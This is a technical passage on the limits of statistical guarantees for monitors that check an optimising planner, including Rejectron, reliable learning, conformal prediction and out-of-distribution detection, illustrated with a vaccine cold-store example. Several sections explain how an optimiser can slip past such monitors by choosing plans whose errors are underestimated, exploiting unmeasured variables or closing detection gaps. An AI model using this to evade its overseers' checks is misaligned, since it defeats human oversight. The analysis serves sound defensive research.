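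Judging cases in batches helps against an optimiser. Once an adversary finds one mistake in an ordinary classifier, it can repeat the same case forever, just as the planner can turn the vents every night. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a learner can't defend against this if it judges each case separately. Rejectron can defend against repetition because many copies of one mistake make up a large share of the batch. In an experiment with handwritten letters, the researchers filled the test set with repeated copies of letters that the classifier misread. A related algorithm that needs no labels rejected mostly these copies and reached high accuracy on the rest.

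A bound on the share of mistakes still allows many of them. With a bound of 7.6%, a planner could get 760 silent passes in a batch of 10,000. The builders also have to wait for the whole batch, by which time the vaccine may have spoiled. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that rejections can still be useful in retrospect, for example by flagging lung scans that show a new disease.

Rejections can also fall unfairly on one group. The researchers advise against using the method to make up for unbalanced training data, such as a set of photographs with few dark-skinned faces, because the system would reject those faces far more often.

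Finally, the proof assumes that the correct label for a case never changes and that some rule in the class always gives it. If the best rule is wrong in a share η of cases in both conditions, no learner can guarantee rates of error and rejection below the order of √η. When η is 1%, that limit is around 10%, up to a constant factor.

### A guarantee for each verdict

In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a learner whose definite answers are always correct. Like the "I don't know" learner that is not allowed to make mistakes, it answers only where all the rules in its class that fit the labelled examples agree. If the true rule is in the class, it is one of these rules, so the answer must be right. Where two of them disagree, either could be the true one, so no learner could guarantee an answer.

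The learner also gives a *reliability radius*. Its answer remains correct if someone has changed the input by less than that distance. Suppose a laboratory found vaccine good at every temperature from 3 to 7 °C and spoiled at 1 and 10 °C. The builders know only that the acceptable temperatures form one unbroken range:

| Reading | Verdict | Reliability radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | Pass | 2 °C |
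| 6.5 °C | Pass | 0.5 °C |
| 8 °C | Unknown | None |
| 12 °C | Fail | 2 °C |

The "pass" at 5 °C is right as long as the vaccine's temperature is less than 2 °C from the reading. Turning the vents creates a difference of 9 °C, so the guarantee no longer applies, but the verdict and the radius stay the same. The builders need a separate reason to believe that nothing can shift the reading by 2 °C.

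This guarantee requires more abstentions. For linear rules and a family of distributions that includes the normal, Balcan and colleagues prove a limit on how many abstentions an attacker can force. If the attacker can move each case by 0.05 standard deviations, the share of cases that still get a guaranteed answer is at least about 90%, minus a term that shrinks with more training data.

Under distribution shift, the learner's definite answers stay correct even if the old and new states don't overlap. The share of new cases that get a definite answer is at least 1 − Θε − δ, where ε shrinks as the training set grows. The coefficient Θ is large if rules that nearly agree in the old conditions often disagree in the new ones. An unfavourable shift therefore makes the learner return "unknown" more often. How to build such a learner efficiently with neural networks is still an open question.

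### Conformal prediction

The guarantees so far require the true rule, or something close to it, to belong to a known class. *Conformal prediction* works without this assumption. It uses the past errors of any model to turn that model's predictions into ranges that contain the true value with a chosen probability. Huriot and colleagues set the margin of their safety filter in a similar way.

Suppose a model predicts the vaccine's temperature, and the builders compare nine predictions with measurements not used in training. The errors, measured minus predicted temperature, are −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 °C. The model now predicts 5 °C for a new hour. If the new hour is of the same kind as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order of all ten errors, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. The vaccine will therefore be at or below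 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 °C with a probability of at least 90%.

This argument works no matter how bad the model is. A worse model has larger errors, so the limit is higher and the monitor returns "unknown" more often. But the 90% is an average over all hours. If the store's door is open in one hour out of 20, the limit could be wrong every time the door is open and still hold in 95% of hours.

The argument fails when a planner chooses the new case. Suppose the planner compares n plans that would all leave the vaccine at the same temperature, and picks the one with the lowest prediction. This is the plan whose prediction is furthest below the truth. If m past errors set the limit and all the errors are independent, the largest of the n + m errors is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that the winning plan breaks the limit is therefore

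n/(n + m).

| Plans compared | Limit based on 9 past errors | Limit based on 999 past errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 1% |
| 100 | 92% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

More data delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The calculation also assumes that the planner's options have the same kinds of error as the logged hours, which is too optimistic if the planner can take actions that aren't in the logs.

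### Correcting for the planner's choices

Weighting the logged hours can restore the guarantee if the builders know how the planner's choices differ from those in the logs. Suppose the logs cover 20 hours, and the fans were on for 16 of them. The model's errors were at most 0.5 °C in those 16 hours, and 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.8 °C in the four hours when the fans were off. The planner now switches the fans off 80% of the time instead of 20%. Each logged hour with the fans off therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each hour with the fans on gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

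For a new plan with the fans off, the total weight is 24, including 4 for the plan itself, whose error could be larger than any so far. The limit is the smallest past error that covers the required share of the total weight. If the model predicts 5 °C for the new plan, the limits are:

| Required probability | Limit without weights | Limit with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 °C | 7.8 °C |
| 90% | 7.0 °C | None |

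At 90%, the logged hours have too little weight to support any limit, so the monitor must return "unknown". Without weights, it would have returned "pass" at 7.0 °C, although one of the four similar hours had an error that would have exceeded this limit.

These weights assume that the new conditions don't depend on the logs. But a planner that learns from the logs chooses its actions partly because of chance patterns in them. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this *feedback covariate shift*. It arises, for example, when scientists train a model on measured molecules and use it to choose which molecules to make next. The paper extends conformal prediction so that it remains valid under this shift for any regression model. Each logged action's weight must then reflect how likely the planner would have been to choose that action after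 learning from the other data.

Builders can use this correction only if they know the planner's probability of choosing each action. A planner that always picks the best plan may give almost every logged action a probability of zero, which leaves too little weight to support a limit. The same happens with an action that never appears in the logs, and in both cases the correct answer is "unknown".

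But the builders can calculate weights only for actions they record. If the logs leave out the vents, an hour with the vents turned gets the same weight as an ordinary hour, and the monitor may pass it.

### When no learner can recognise the unfamiliar

Novelty detectors have a harder task than the learners described so far, because they have no data from the new conditions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a detector can succeed. It defines detection as *learnable* if some algorithm's error approaches the best possible as the number of familiar examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in a stated family.

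Detection isn't learnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap, which is the mixed-cell problem again. Suppose familiar hours have readings of 4 or 5 °C and unfamiliar ones have readings of 5 or 6 °C, each equally likely. Let α be the share of hours that are unfamiliar. Accepting a reading of 5 °C causes an error in α/2 of all hours, and rejecting it causes an error in (1 − α)/2. It is therefore better to accept if α is 1% and to reject if α is 99%. The logs look identical in both cases because they contain only familiar hours, so no amount of logged data can show which choice is right.

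Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, detection isn't learnable if the rules have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many points, as is usual for neural networks. They prove similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to choose a threshold.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) went further and removed the limits on the rules. It also let the learner collect as many examples as it needed, with no maximum set in advance. Detection was still impossible, because infinitely many arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar states fit any finite set of examples. If the logs contain readings of 5.1 and 5.2 °C, an unfamiliar state could still lie anywhere between them.

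Detection can become possible if the builders know more about the states:

| What the builders know | Can a detector learn? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar states never overlap | No |
| There is a gap of more than τ between them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the probability density of one group is smooth | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the familiar states form a convex region | No, if there are two or more readings |
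| The same, and the familiar states have a probability density | Yes, but no number of examples set in advance is always enough |

When the gap is known, the detector accepts every state within τ of a logged example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar state, and its false alarms become rarer as the logs grow. If the builders also know the maximum size of the familiar region, they can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

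If the region is convex, the detector can accept everything between its examples. With only two logged hours, that is the straight line between their readings, whereas a box monitor would accept the whole rectangle around them.

A finite number of possible readings also helps, as long as familiar and unfamiliar readings never overlap. If a thermometer shows only whole degrees, for example, the detector can wait until it has seen almost every familiar reading and then accept only the ones it has seen. This is unrealistic with many features, because the logs would have to contain nearly all the familiar combinations of readings.

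Detectors do better on benchmarks than the negative results might suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that this is because benchmark data have helpful properties such as gaps. This explanation is plausible and fits the weaker results on near shifts. But a planner may benefit from closing the gap, and the cold store's readings already have no gap when the door is open.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

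An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting such inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than many researchers have assumed.

The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes. Suppose three switches report whether the cold store's door is shut, and they all agree unless someone tampers with them. A monitor that returns "unknown" whenever they disagree detects tampering with one or two switches. The same switches can also correct tampering with one, because the other two outvote it. In general, a code that can detect n errors can correct half as many.

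Suppose a detector is robust up to distance ε. It classifies the original input correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every version of that input within ε. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never abstains and is robust up to distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, return its answer.
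2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that one.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original input is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector's answer is correct for any input it accepts within that distance.

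The result helps builders judge claims about detectors, but it doesn't help them build better classifiers, because the search may take impractically long. One published detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on small photographs up to a distance of 2.9. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% accuracy up to 1.45, where the best known classifier at the time reached only 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors he checked implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

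The theorem doesn't prove these claims false, because a slow search might achieve what fast classifiers could not. Tramèr considers this unlikely, arguing that robust classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing time, and the conversion needs no extra data. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors. Most of the original tests had used a fixed set of attacks instead of an attacker who adapts to the detector, which is the same mistake as testing a monitor only on old logs.

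One claim was implausible even without the theorem. A detector for handwritten digits was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can turn one digit into another.

Detection still has an advantage, because it can work at twice the distance. Mathematically certified results closely match this. A certified classifier for small photographs had 39% accuracy at distance 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. But the theorem needs a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't directly cover attacks such as stickers on an object. A planner that can carry out any plan is not limited to small changes either.

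### The guarantees compared

The table assumes that the builders apply each method to the cold store's readings. Its last column shows what happens if they omit a variable that affects the vaccine, such as the vent position. The same omission can invalidate a proof based on a model of the world.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Does it survive an optimiser? | Effect of a variable that nobody measured |
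|---|---|---|---|
| Testable learning: a rule accepted for new conditions is wrong in at most a share ε of cases | A known class contains an accurate rule, the old data have a suitable distribution, and the builders have unlabelled new data | Only while the optimiser produces the same distribution of states as in the sample | The error can reach 100% while the learner still accepts |
| Rejectron: at most a share ε of a batch is accepted and misjudged | The true rule is in a known class and doesn't change | Yes, for the batch as a whole, but individual bad plans can pass | The readings no longer determine the right label, so the bound fails |
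| Reliable prediction: every definite answer is right | The true rule is in a known class, and nobody has changed the input by more than the stated radius | Yes, within the radius | It can shift a reading beyond the radius without any sign |
| Conformal prediction: the range contains the true value with a chosen probability | The new case is of the same kind as the past ones | No | None if the variable behaves as it did in the past. Otherwise, the guarantee fails |
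| Weighted conformal prediction: the same, after a shift | The builders know how likely each action was in the past and is now, and actions still have the same effects | Yes, if the weights reflect how the optimiser chooses | The weights are wrong if the optimiser changes the variable |
| Detection with a known gap: no unfamiliar state passes | Unfamiliar states differ from familiar ones by more than τ in the readings | Yes, if the optimiser cannot close the gap | A state that differs only in this variable passes as familiar |
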